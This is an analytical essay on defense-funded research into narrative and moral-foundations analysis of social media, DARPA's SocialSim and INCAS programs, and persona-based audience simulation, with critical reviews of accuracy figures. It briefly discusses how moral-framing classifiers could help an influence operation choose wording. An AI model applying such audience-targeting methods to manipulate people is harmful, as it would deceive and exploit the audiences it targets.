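Narrative analysis has lasted better than the neuroscience. By 2018 Corman was studying text with Navy funding. ASU News' *Office of Naval Research awards ASU $1.6 million to study Russian propaganda* (2018) describes a plan to examine thousands of news items and social media posts from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania for signs that Russia was preparing to invade. Another Arizona State analyst won a Minerva award to combine narrative analysis with computer science, according to the ASU Global Security Initiative (2025).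 DARPA had asked for neuroscience, so the change of method fits the idea that funders influence how researchers study a subject. The purpose also changed, from measuring an audience's response to working out what the storyteller was planning.

DARPA was already funding Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA), a program to develop software that would merge reports from many media into a common "storyline" and then generate competing explanations of what had happened (OODA Loop, *DARPA Wades into Murky Multimedia Information Streams to Catch Big Meaning*, 2017).

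In 2018 the National Academies held a workshop on narratives as part of a wider survey of social science for national security. *Understanding Narratives for National Security* (2018) describes how one speaker, Franzosi, turned stories into data. His software looks for a subject, a verb and an object, as in "soldiers burned the village". It helped him extract 250,000 such sequences from about 50,000 newspaper articles published between 1919 and 1922. A researcher can then count who attacked whom and see how the pattern changes from month to month.

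Counting actions in this way provides no information about readers, and someone at the workshop asked whether computer models of narrative accounted for the link to behavior. Participants also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine unites the world by releasing moving stories. One participant objected that persuasion usually happens in one-on-one conversation. In 2018, no machine could hold such conversations convincingly with millions of people at once.

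Language models have since made the extraction much easier. An analyst can ask a model, in ordinary words, to list the events in a post, name whom the writer blames and state the conclusion the writer wants readers to draw. The model can also group posts that tell the same story in different words, which keyword searches did badly. Analysts still need to check a sample by hand, because a model may add a motive that the writer only hinted at or never had in mind.

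Finlayson and Islam (2025), researchers at Florida International University, use AI to analyze the stories in disinformation. In their example, the FBI traced a fabricated video to a Russian group within days, but it already had millions of views. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock also aims for speed. It received $5 million from the Army for work through 2025, including tools for analyzing online threats in "near real-time", as Faller (2023) reports in *UA Little Rock receives $5 million from Army Research Office*.

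The Pentagon is now funding a permanent center for this kind of research. Universities will set up the National Center for Narrative Intelligence under a grant for fiscal year 2026, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). The center's stated tasks, none of which explicitly involves the brain, are to train staff, build research infrastructure and networks, and provide strategic analysis for the department's leaders.

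## How moral language became something software could count

Software that extracts events from a story can list who attacked whom, but not which values the storyteller wants readers to defend. A post about a burned village might appeal to pity for the families, loyalty to their nation or disgust at a defiled mosque, and each appeal may move different people. Defense agencies in the United States and Australia have helped fund research on software that distinguishes these appeals. The software's categories come from moral foundations theory, which predates DARPA's social media program.

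### Five kinds of moral concern

Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few types. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published an early version in 2004. The classic form has five foundations, each with a virtue and a matching vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

Suppose some residents want to close a chemical plant. They could argue that:

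- its fumes make children ill (care);
- the owner keeps the profits while the neighbors pay the medical bills (fairness);
- the owner has abandoned the town that built the company (loyalty);
- the managers ignore the inspectors' orders (authority);
- its waste fouls a river that people hold sacred (purity).

Moral framing means presenting an issue in terms of a moral value. In surveys, American liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five moral foundations more evenly. A campaigner who knew an audience's values could therefore choose an argument to match. DARPA's INCAS program later used moral values to divide audiences into groups.

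### Word lists and word vectors

The oldest way to measure moral language is to count words. In 2009 Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek compared sermons from liberal and conservative churches using the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which assigns words to the virtue or vice of each foundation. Anyone can repeat such a count and see which words produced a score. But a count ignores context. It scores a remark that a dog is so cute the writer could murder it as harm, and misses a description of a beating that uses none of the listed words.

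Word vectors help with the missing words. Software reads a large collection of text and gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers. In a method called distributed dictionary representation, researchers pick a few typical words for a foundation and average their vectors. They also average the vectors of the words in a tweet, then compare the two averages by the cosine of the angle between them:

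cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in a and b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means they have little in common.

Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If "protect" is (5, 2) and "compassion" is (3, 4), the average for care is (4, 3). The words in "volunteers sheltered families" average (3, 4). Both averages have a length of 5, so their cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. The words in "tickets cost more" average (4, −3), which gives a cosine of (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. The tweet about the volunteers scores high for care although it contains neither "protect" nor "compassion". But averaging ignores word order and grammar, so "we must protect them" and "we must not protect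 them" get nearly the same score.

### Thirteen students and 35,108 tweets

A trained classifier learns from examples, so somebody first has to label thousands of them by hand. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, describes the best-known set, which contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2015 Baltimore protests, the 2016 presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California labeled the tweets. At least three of them read each tweet and marked any of the ten virtues and vices they saw, or none.

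The National Science Foundation and the Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the work. The researchers say they chose topics that mattered to social science and covered a wide range of moral concerns. Nearly all the topics are arguments among Americans, which would be surprising if the Army had been choosing material for use abroad.

Moral language was rare even on these topics, so the researchers used word-vector scores to find tweets likely to contain it. The corpus therefore has a higher share of moral tweets than Twitter normally does, and their moral language is probably more obvious. A classifier that does well on the corpus may do worse elsewhere.

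The students often disagreed. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The students' kappa was 0.27 overall and 0.16 for purity. Hoover and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low for rare categories, and they also give an adjusted version, which is 0.91 for purity.

The adjusted figure is easy to misread for rare categories, because a high score mostly shows that people agree on which tweets don't belong to the category. If two students read 100 tweets and each marks two as being about purity, with no overlap, they still agree on the other 96, and the adjusted score is 0.92. Ordinary kappa would be slightly below zero.

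The researchers settled disagreements by vote and counted a tie as a yes. Among election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% of the moral labels that passed the vote were ties. A classifier trained on the results learns partly from labels that only half the annotators chose.

Hoover and colleagues then compared four methods by their F-scores. An F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, with recall (R), the share of true items found, using the formula 2PR / (P + R). The table gives results for all seven topics together. For the word lists and vectors, a simple classifier learned to turn the scores they gave each item into a yes or no.

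| Method | Any moral content | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word list | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Updated word list | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The neural network, which reads the words in order, did best in every column. Software could tell fairly well whether a tweet had moral content, but was much worse at identifying which moral foundation it expressed. Word vectors were less accurate than a plain word list for both care and purity.

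### When the topic changes

The researchers also trained a separate neural network on each topic and tested it on other tweets about the same topic. For purity, the F-score was 0.57 on All Lives Matter and 0.04 on hate speech, where the network found only about 2% of the purity tweets. The hate speech score was low partly because only slightly more than 2% of those tweets had a purity label. But the Hurricane Sandy network scored only 0.15 for purity, even though the students had marked degradation in 14% of the tweets on that topic.

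All these networks were trained and tested on the same topic. Classifying tweets on a new topic is harder, because the same words can carry different moral weight. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Freddie Gray, the Black man whose death after an arrest set off the Baltimore protests. His name probably means something very different in a Black Lives Matter tweet than in an All Lives Matter tweet. They advise anyone studying a new topic to label some tweets about it first.

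Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, tested whether a classifier trained on one platform works on another. Their corpus has 16,123 comments from Reddit, where posts can be much longer than tweets. A classifier trained on Twitter scored 0.54 for purity on other tweets, but only 0.34 on Reddit. A classifier trained on Reddit scored 0.51 there, so Reddit comments were not much harder to classify in themselves. For care, training on Twitter instead of Reddit lowered the score on Reddit comments from 0.62 to 0.43. The two sets differ in period and subject as well as platform, so it is unclear which difference lowered the scores most.

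This is a serious problem for a military user. An analyst in a crisis is likely to face a new topic, perhaps in a new language, with no time to have students label thousands of posts.

### Language models

Large language models can label posts without first being trained on thousands of labeled examples, but in one test they did worse than an older, much smaller model that had been trained that way. In a later revision of their paper, Trager and colleagues asked two open models, Llama 3 and Ministral, to label the Reddit comments. With a few examples in the prompt, the best scores were 0.44 for care and 0.21 for purity. BERT, the older model, which the researchers had trained on labeled comments, scored 0.62 and 0.51.

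A newer comparison is more favorable to prompting. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, trained a Llama model on four labeled collections and tested it on five others. Two agencies of the Australian defense department helped pay for the research. The trained model had F-scores of 0.55 to 0.72 on the familiar collections and 0.38 to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On three of the five unfamiliar collections, at least one model that was only prompted did better. The gap was widest on a set of short scenarios, where a prompted model called Qwen scored 0.79, but psychologists had written those scenarios to illustrate each foundation, and real posts are rarely so clear.

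The open models in both studies are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones would probably do better. But a better model can't remove disagreement among the people who set the right answers. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) used a language model to label the moral foundations, targets and emotions of hostile tweets from state-backed campaigns. On borderline cases of hostility, three human experts agreed with one another at kappas of only 0.37 to 0.50, and the best of 19 models reached 0.60 against the experts' majority view. Labeling moral foundations is at least as much a matter of judgment as labeling hostility.

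### Moral tweets and violence in Baltimore

The best-known use of these methods is a study of protest by Mooijman, Hoover and three colleagues (2018), who asked whether moral language online is associated with street violence. The Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. According to the paper's funding statement, the funders had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication.

After Gray died in April 2015, people protested in Baltimore and other American cities. The researchers bought tweets from those cities, trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labeled tweets, and used it to sort 18 million as moral or not. They used news coverage to classify 12 days as having no protest, 11 as having peaceful protests and four as having violent ones.

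Days with violent protests had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without protests. The total number of tweets rose by only about 8%, so a general rise in tweeting explains little of the increase. Days with peaceful protests had no clear increase in moral tweets. The 1.88 figure is a rough estimate because there were only four violent days, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.8.

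People also tweet about violence after it happens, so comparing days can't show which came first. Mooijman and Hoover looked at hours instead, using arrests in Baltimore as a stand-in for violence. They applied a Granger test, which checks whether adding the past of one series improves a forecast based on another series' own past. Moral tweets and arrests each helped to predict the other, but the statistical evidence was stronger for tweets predicting arrests. An increase of one standard deviation in moral tweets over four hours (on a logarithmic scale) went with 27% more arrests in the next hour.

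The tweets may have predicted arrests without causing them. News that a march was about to start could have produced both angry tweets and a larger police presence, and more police can make more arrests even if the crowd behaves no differently. The tweets came from many cities, but the arrests were all in the Baltimore area. The researchers call the results suggestive, not conclusive.

Three follow-up studies looked at attitudes. In the first, 275 people rated how much they saw protesting against the far right as a moral issue, with the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, as the example. They also rated how acceptable violence against far-right protesters was. Those who saw the protest as more of a moral issue were somewhat more accepting of violence, whatever their politics.

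The other two studies, with 201 and 289 people, added an experiment. The researchers told participants, at random, that either most or few Americans shared their moral values. Seeing the issue as moral was associated with accepting violence only among people who believed most others agreed with them. The effect barely passed the usual test of significance in the smaller study (p = 0.049) but was much clearer in the larger one (p = 0.001).

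This is good evidence that believing others agree makes a difference. The evidence that moral feeling itself leads people to accept violence is weaker, because the researchers measured how moral people found the issue but did not change it. No one in these studies did anything violent. Participants rated the violence on a seven-point scale, and the average answer was below the midpoint every time.

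Mooijman and Hoover suggest that officials could use social networks to track and predict violence at protests. An Army sponsor might well be interested in that, but so would any police department, and the funding statement is evidence against the sponsor having directly steered the research. Most clearly, the money made a large and expensive dataset affordable.

### From Baltimore to Africa

*The Correlation Between Moral Lexicon and Violent Protests* (Reber, 2022), a master's thesis by an Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, cites the Baltimore study as support for the expected link between the two. Reber expanded the Moral Foundations Dictionary to 1,157 English words and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. He then searched 214 million tweets posted in and around Africa between August 2013 and July 2014 and found at least one moral word in 22% of them.

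Reber divided Africa into squares about 50 kilometers wide and compared each month's moral tweets with reports of violent protest. He allowed for income, type of government and other unrest. Places and months with a larger share of moral tweets had more violent protest, as he had predicted. He had also expected words for vices to be associated with more violence, but the results were mixed. Words about care and loyalty were associated with more violence, and words about harm and sanctity (another name for purity) with less.

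These results are hard to interpret. Words about care and harm often appear together, and when a statistical model includes overlapping measures, one can get a positive sign and the other a negative sign more or less by accident. Because the tweets and protests are from the same month, it is also unclear which came first. Reber admits that word counts miss context and that machine translation makes mistakes.

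He nevertheless recommends that governments track moral language during unrest. He adds that a government could use moral themes itself, "such as a focus on themes of sanctity", to counter an adversary's attempts to influence its people. The study did not test such messages, so it provides no evidence that they would calm a crowd. The thesis lists no sponsor and does not represent the Defense Department's views. Still, within four years, an Army-sponsored paper had become part of an Army officer's case for moral counter-messaging, without any formal transition.

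### The White Helmets and the search for "concerns"

DARPA's programs brought moral foundations theory closer to influence operations. As part of SocialSim, a DARPA program to simulate online behavior, the contractor Leidos supplied researchers with about a million tweets about the White Helmets. These Syrian volunteers pulled people from bombed buildings during the civil war, and a Russian-backed campaign accused them of working for terrorists and staging chemical attacks. *Quantifying Latent Moral Foundations in Twitter Narratives* (Mutlu, Oghaz and colleagues, 2020) scores the tweets with an extended word list and acknowledges a DARPA grant.

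They found that the balance among the five foundations stayed much the same for 13 months, while the strength of the moral language rose and fell with events. Tweets about care and harm were the least common but had the strongest scores. According to the paper, 57% of the tweets had more moral words than non-moral ones. By Reber's list, only 22% of tweets had even one moral word. The two sets of tweets differ in topic and language, but a gap that large suggests the result depends heavily on the choice of list.

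The method also can't distinguish a smear from the reply to it, which is what a defender would most want. "They save children" and "they only pretend to save children" both score for care. DARPA's influence is easier to see here than in the Baltimore study, because its program supplied the data and so largely set the subject. The researchers may well have chosen the theory themselves.

Mather, Dorr and colleagues (2022), in *From Stance to Concern*, also worked under DARPA contracts. They define a "concern" as a topic combined with one or more moral values, and built software to find concerns in tweets about the 2017 French election. For example, a tweet complaining that the Vatican has a guarded wall and lets in no refugees counts as a concern about immigration that involves harm, authority and degradation. The researchers hoped these labels would help reveal influence attempts, since a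 single organizer may be behind many accounts that appeal to the same value on the same topic.

An expert could set up the topics for a new subject in only two to four hours, which is an advantage in a crisis. Moral labeling was much less reliable. The researchers expanded an existing word list from about 2,850 to 8,473 terms and tested it on 50 tweets. With the larger list, they found 43 of the 66 correct moral labels, up from 13 with the old one, but false labels also rose from 28 to 181. The statement that Emmanuel Macron "is center right" was labeled an appeal to care, authority, betrayal and purity because of the words "center" and "right".

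The two people who labeled the test tweets agreed fairly well on topics (kappa 0.66) but hardly at all on moral values (0.16). The researchers therefore used only one person's moral labels as the correct answers. When they tested a rival classifier trained on the Hurricane Sandy tweets, its F-score fell from 0.61 on tweets about the hurricane to 0.30 on tweets about the election.

### Do moral messages persuade?

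Measuring moral language matters for influence operations only if moral framing changes what people think or do, and some experiments suggest that it does. For *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave Americans messages about the environment. Most environmental appeals are about harm and care, and liberals respond to them more than conservatives do. When the message was about purity instead, stressing contamination and filth, the difference between the two groups largely disappeared. The researchers measured attitudes right after people read the message, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasted.

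Behavior has been harder to change. In *Moral Framing and Charitable Donation* (2018), Joe Hoover, who also led the work on the Twitter corpus, and four colleagues found that language about care and loyalty tended to appear with talk of giving in tweets about Hurricane Sandy. In experiments, people also thought that appeals using such language would motivate donors. But when the researchers tested the appeals on hypothetical and real donations, they found no reliable effect. The experiments did not match each message to its reader's values, so matched appeals might do better. Still, the results show that patterns in tweets and people's opinions about what is persuasive can be poor predictors of what people do.

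The evidence on whether moral messages spread has a similar weakness. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2017 that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. In 2021, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn reexamined the idea with several sets of tweets and found that counting such words predicted retweets no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z.

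*Targeting Audiences' Moral Values Shapes Misinformation Sharing* (2025), by Suhaib Abdurahman and colleagues, links the sharing of misinformation to how well a post's moral framing fits its audience's values. This is closer to the worry about influence operations than the donation experiments are. However, someone may share a post because it expresses loyalty to a group, without believing it or changing their mind about anything.

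Fu and Rizoiu took up the same question with Twitter data on COVID-19 from spring 2020. They tried to predict which users would repeatedly retweet which others, and measured success by how often the software ranked a real pair above a false one. Guessing would give 50%. Software using only the moral language of the person being retweeted scored 84%. But software using information about users' contacts and behavior scored 90%, and adding moral language raised that only to 92%. People mostly retweet those they already interact with. Since such people also tend to have similar values, the data can't show how much the moral language itself contributed.

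Judging by these studies, matching a message to an audience's values can probably shift stated attitudes and may help the message spread. The evidence that it changes what people do is much weaker. Someone planning an influence operation might still find a small effect worthwhile if the message reached millions of people, and could use the same classifiers to choose its wording.

### Objections to the theory

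Much of the psychology behind these tools comes from Western countries. Mather and colleagues warn that people in many other places care more about physical and economic security, which the five foundations largely leave out. Translating a word list, as Reber did, doesn't solve this, because the categories stay the same. Supporters of the theory have responded by revising it. Mohammad Atari and colleagues used surveys from many countries for a 2023 version that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match effort or merit. The Reddit corpus uses this version.

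Better theory has not yet produced software that works well across cultures. Fu and Rizoiu's detector scored 0.38 on Brazilian political comments, its worst result, even though some of its training data were in Portuguese.

Psychologists also dispute the categories. Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm, and that people who condemn something as impure see a victim in it too. Oliver Scott Curry bases his categories on cooperation instead and identifies seven domains, including family, heroism and property. Haidt and others have proposed liberty as another foundation, and Mather and colleagues regret leaving it out because anger at the government is common in elections.

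One answer is that a tool needs useful categories more than true ones. Fu and Rizoiu combined the five foundations with Curry's seven domains, and the F-score on debate arguments fell from 0.54 to 0.43 when they removed Curry's domains. This is a reasonable defense of a classifier, but it gives little support to claims about what an audience values, because a label can help software match other people's labels without describing anything readers care about.

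The annotators' politics may be the most awkward problem. Ten of the 13 students who labeled the Twitter corpus leaned liberal. On a scale from 0 to 5, their concern for purity averaged 1.46, against 3.67 for care. The five students who labeled the Reddit comments also leaned liberal and came from richer families than the average American. The guide for the Twitter annotators gives the example of someone calling what is happening with abortion "reprehensible". This is probably a complaint about women's rights, and so about fairness, if the writer is a liberal, but it may be about purity if the writer is a conservative Christian.

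The researchers knew about the problem. They told the annotators to rely mainly on what a post plainly said and not to guess at the writer's intentions. They also collected information on the annotators' politics and values so others could study their influence. Trager and colleagues tried adapting their classifiers to individual annotators, which helped a little but did not change which methods worked best.

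None of this shows how conservatives would have labeled the same posts. Until researchers ask a group of conservatives to label them, an analyst who uses these classifiers to look for appeals to purity is relying on the judgment of students who mostly didn't care much about purity.

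## Simulating, segmenting and tracking audiences

DARPA funded two programs to predict how the public will respond to a post, which software that labels the post's moral appeals can't do. Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim), which opened to applicants in 2017, was meant to predict how information would spread through a population. Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), which followed in 2020, was meant to help analysts spot a foreign influence campaign and see which groups were responding to it.

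### Rehearsing on an artificial public

In 2017 the US government relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread online. Their accuracy was unknown, according to *SocialSim*, DARPA's web page for its simulation program. With a good simulation, officials could test a message on an artificial population before releasing it. Pfautz (2017), the program manager, told applicants in *Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior (SocialSim)* that simulation could help with training, wargaming and choosing the best course of action, "without the potential consequences of operating in the real world". His examples included Chinese censorship and the use of social media after the Haiti earthquake.

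DARPA expected to spend $42 million on SocialSim, the same as its estimate for SMISC. Virginia Tech (2017) announced an award of more than $6.7 million over four years for the team it led, and the University of Central Florida's *DARPA SocialSim* page lists another award of $6.2 million. DARPA barred whoever ran the tests from also building a simulator.

Some simulations treat a population as a single mass through which information spreads like an epidemic. They run quickly but leave out the differences between people. Others give each simulated person, or agent, its own behavior, which can be more accurate but takes much more computing. DARPA hoped to combine the two approaches.

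An early challenge concerned GitHub, a website where programmers store code in project folders called repositories and work on it together. DARPA gave the teams 30 months of the site's activity records and asked them to simulate activity in February 2018. Each team had to produce a list of events, with the time, type of action, user and repository for each. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory devised the scoring, with separate measures for individuals, communities and the whole site. One measure compared the simulated list of the 500 most popular users with the real one.

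*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the winning entries. The simulation, with about 3 million agents taking 30 million actions, ran on one computer in around 20 minutes. None of the six models the team tried was best on every measure, but the most successful overall were fairly simple. The software counted how often each user had taken each kind of action, then drew that user's next actions at random in the same proportions.

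The simplest of the six replayed the previous two weeks with new dates. It did about as well as most of the others at predicting which users and repositories would be popular, and was one of the two best at predicting how many people would contribute to a repository each day. It was much worse at predicting how many problems users would report for each repository. Blythe and colleagues point out that copying the past works on GitHub because users change their habits slowly. It works less well for newcomers, who have no habits to copy and accounted for almost 20% of recent events.

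The researchers came from Notre Dame, USC and Indiana, and one of them, Kristina Lerman, had worked on SMISC. They probably wouldn't have simulated a site for programmers if DARPA hadn't set the challenge, so this is fairly strong evidence that the program influenced what they studied, at least for a while.

Later challenges moved closer to influence operations. *Deep Agent* (Garibay, Oghaz and colleagues, 2020) reports that in December 2018 the teams simulated talk of cryptocurrencies, cyber threats and software flaws on GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. Researchers in the program then studied the White Helmets, the 2019 political crisis in Venezuela and Chinese investment in Pakistan and East Africa.

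### Last week as a forecast

In *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals*, Ng, Horawalavithana and Iamnitchi (2021) tried to predict a week of activity on Twitter and YouTube for each day and topic. Their models learned from past activity, and some also used news reports, records of armed conflict and discussions on Reddit. The researchers compared three versions of their model with three baselines, simple methods that any serious forecast should beat. One baseline repeated the previous week's activity, and another was a Hawkes process, a formula first used for earthquakes, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

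The table gives the average error in the week's total, as a percentage of the true total. A forecast of 190 posts when people wrote 100 has an error of 90%.

| Subject and platform | Best of the three models | Best baseline | Repeating last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 90% | 125% | 399% |
| Venezuela, YouTube | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| China and Pakistan, Twitter | 76% | 188% | 825% |
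| China and Pakistan, YouTube | 50% | 51% | 67% |

The models clearly beat the baselines on Twitter but not on YouTube. Even on Twitter the errors were large, although a few badly predicted topics may have pushed up the averages. For each day of the week they were predicting, the best Twitter models could use the previous day's news, but a real planner forecasting the week in advance would not have news from that week. The version that relied only on past activity had errors of 107% for Venezuela and 102% for China and Pakistan, still lower than any baseline's.

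The choice of measure can also give a less useful forecast a better score. Only one of the models predicted a burst of tweets about Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late president, but it got the date wrong by a few days. On a measure that compares the forecast with reality day by day, it did worse than baselines that predicted almost no change. A mistimed burst counts as two errors, one on the predicted day and one on the actual day, while a flat forecast is wrong only on the actual day. Someone watching for an influence campaign would rather have the mistimed warning than the flat forecast.

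In its challenges, DARPA compared researchers' forecasts with a repeat of the recent past. Academic reviewers of the same researchers' papers kept asking instead for a comparison with ARIMA, a standard statistical method, according to Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*. When Ng's team tested the baselines against each other, repeating the past did best on a combination of six measures, though the best baseline varied by topic and platform. Repeating the past predicted one week's total of tweets about China and Pakistan to within 1%.

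The same method had an average error of 825% on the same subject in the earlier study. The 1% figure pools five topics, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The two studies also covered different weeks, and a forecast that repeats last week will be accurate in a quiet period and badly wrong just after a crisis. A simulator that beats this forecast may do so only because of the week tested.

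A more basic problem is that a model can forecast ordinary activity without predicting the effect of a message. An official choosing between two messages needs to know what each would change, but an agent that copies its user's habits will behave the same way whichever one the official sends. Ng, Horawalavithana and Iamnitchi built models that used a post's topic but not its wording, and they left testing interventions to future work. DARPA now calls the program "Social Simulation for Evaluating Online Messaging Campaigns", which describes its original ambition better than it describes these tests.

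### Simulated readers

Language models can take a message's wording into account. A researcher can tell a model to answer as a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio, then ask which of two headlines she would click on. With enough of these invented people, or personas, a researcher could in principle test a message on a whole public. Researchers are also trying to simulate crowds. *GA-S³* (2025) uses agents that each represent a group, and includes a test built from 30 online events of 2024, with a week of activity for each.

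So far, simulated personas have not reliably predicted how real people respond. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, used old experiments in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. A language model rated each headline as ten personas with demographic descriptions, and also as a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the personas picked the winning headline 42% of the time and the generic reader 62%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39% and 55%. The personas' rankings were so weakly related to the real ones that they may have been no better than chance.

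This was an exploratory study by one researcher, and neither model was among the best available in 2026. On Reddit posts, the personas did better than the generic reader at picking the winner. So the study shows that adding personas can make predictions worse, but not that it always does.

Richer descriptions may help. Maiorano cites work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from long interviews with real people. The agents matched those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But answering a survey is different from clicking on a headline, and an influence operation can't interview everyone it hopes to reach.

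Background information also explains only part of how people react. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset on reactions to the news, people rated how strongly each item stirred them. The news itself explained 13.1% of the variation in their ratings. Adding information about the readers raised this to 28.6%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

### The five parts of INCAS

INCAS started from the idea that demographics are a poor way to divide an audience. Its manager, Brian Kettler, had also managed SocialSim in its later years. "Propaganda is not new, but the speed and scale of it is new," he said in the DARPA podcast *Unmasking misinformation and manipulation* (2022). Analysts were still searching for keywords and reading hundreds or thousands of documents by hand, and they could easily miss a slow campaign whose posts never trended.

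**Finding the signs of influence.** DARPA wanted software to detect an author's "agenda, concerns, and emotion", according to the call quoted in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon research office wants innovative tools to spot influence campaigns* (2020). Kettler's briefing for applicants, *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)* (2020), gave the example of a blog post against an American military base. The post's agenda, or what its author wants readers to believe or do, is that the United States is poisoning the country and should pay reparations. Its concerns are the divisive issues and moral values it raises, such as pollution and sovereignty. Its emotion is outrage. The companies Smart Information Flow Technologies and Protagonist led teams on this part of the program, as did USC's Information Sciences Institute. USC and Protagonist each received a contract worth $5.4 million, according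 to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *USC intelligence experts join Protagonist in DARPA INCAS project*.

Teams led by USC and the University of Illinois had to find out who was responding to the messages. DARPA wanted them to group people by their reactions first and then look for traits each group shared, instead of starting with fixed categories such as people in their twenties. The traits could be demographic or psychographic (values, worldviews or personality features). DARPA (2021) hypothesized that worldviews, morals and values would be more closely related to people's responses to geopolitical messages than the demographic and personality traits that marketers use. As evidence that such targeting matters, Kettler cited an advertising study in which matching advertisements to people's personalities raised purchases by 50%.

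Uncharted Software led the work on a tool that would model a campaign by linking messages, audiences, events and suspected organizers over time. An analyst might use it to connect the post about the base with similar posts on another platform a month later, see which groups were getting angrier, and record how confident she was that someone was coordinating the posts. DARPA wanted the tool to handle hundreds or thousands of these models at once, each with up to 10,000 elements.

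Lockheed Martin collected news and social media posts and built the system on which the other teams tested their tools. DARPA planned five scenarios in English and two other languages. It suggested Syria, a case borrowed from SocialSim, as a historical scenario and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building projects abroad, as a current one.

**Judging the results.** A research laboratory at the University of Maryland designed the tests and decided what counted as a right answer.

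### The targets

DARPA set numerical targets for each of the first two phases, which both lasted 18 months. A third phase, lasting a year, was to test the tools with a military or intelligence partner.

| What the tools had to do | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect messages with signs of influence | F-score above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
| Identify the agenda, concerns, emotions and other signs | Average F-score above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
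| Identify demographic attributes | F-score above 0.85 for each | Above 0.9 |
| Identify psychographic attributes | Average F-score above 0.7 | Above 0.75 |
| Match signs of influence with the audience's attributes | Accuracy above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| Help analysts understand a campaign | Cohen's d of at least 0.5 on two or more measures | At least 0.8 on three or more |
| Be easy to use | 0.7 out of 1 | 0.8 |

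A high F-score requires both precision (few false alarms) and recall (few misses). The targets for agendas and concerns were ambitious. The expanded word list that Mather and colleagues tested scored only about 0.30 on moral values, which are one part of a concern.

Cohen's d measures how far apart two groups are, compared with how much people within each group differ:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and s is their pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within the groups. DARPA planned to give the same questions about a campaign to analysts with the INCAS tools and analysts without them. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the analysts without the tools average 60 points out of 100. If d is 0.5, the analysts with the tools average 65, and about 69% of them would beat the average analyst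 without the tools. If d is 0.8, they average 68, and about 79% would beat that analyst.

This was the most useful target in the program because it measured whether the tools helped people do their job. It would also have been easy to hit or miss by luck. Kettler's briefing does not give the number of analysts, but with 20 in each group, a measured d of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the tools might be very helpful or no help.

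The targets for psychographic attributes had a different weakness. Evaluators need to know the right answer to calculate an F-score, and a stranger's worldview is hard to know without asking. DARPA allowed teams to survey samples of people, subject to ethics review. Without a survey, evaluators would have to infer people's values from their posts, as the software did. A high score would then show only that the software and the evaluators made similar guesses.

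### A million messages

A detector can meet the first target even if most of the messages it flags in use are false positives. Suppose it finds 80% of influence messages and wrongly flags 20% of the others. On a test set with 100 messages of each kind, it flags 80 influence messages and 20 others, so its precision and recall are both 80% and its F-score is 0.8.

Now suppose an analyst runs it on a million messages, of which 2% are influence messages:

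- Of the 20,000 influence messages, it finds 16,000 and misses 4,000.
- Of the 980,000 others, it wrongly flags 196,000.
- Precision is 16,000 / 212,000, or about 7.5%.

The detector is no worse than before, but ordinary messages now outnumber influence messages 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. The F-score falls to about 0.14. At ten seconds per message, an analyst would need almost 600 hours to read everything the detector flagged. A detector that finds 90% of influence messages and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest would have about 16% precision on the same million messages. To get back to 80% precision while still finding 80% of the influence messages, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of the rest.

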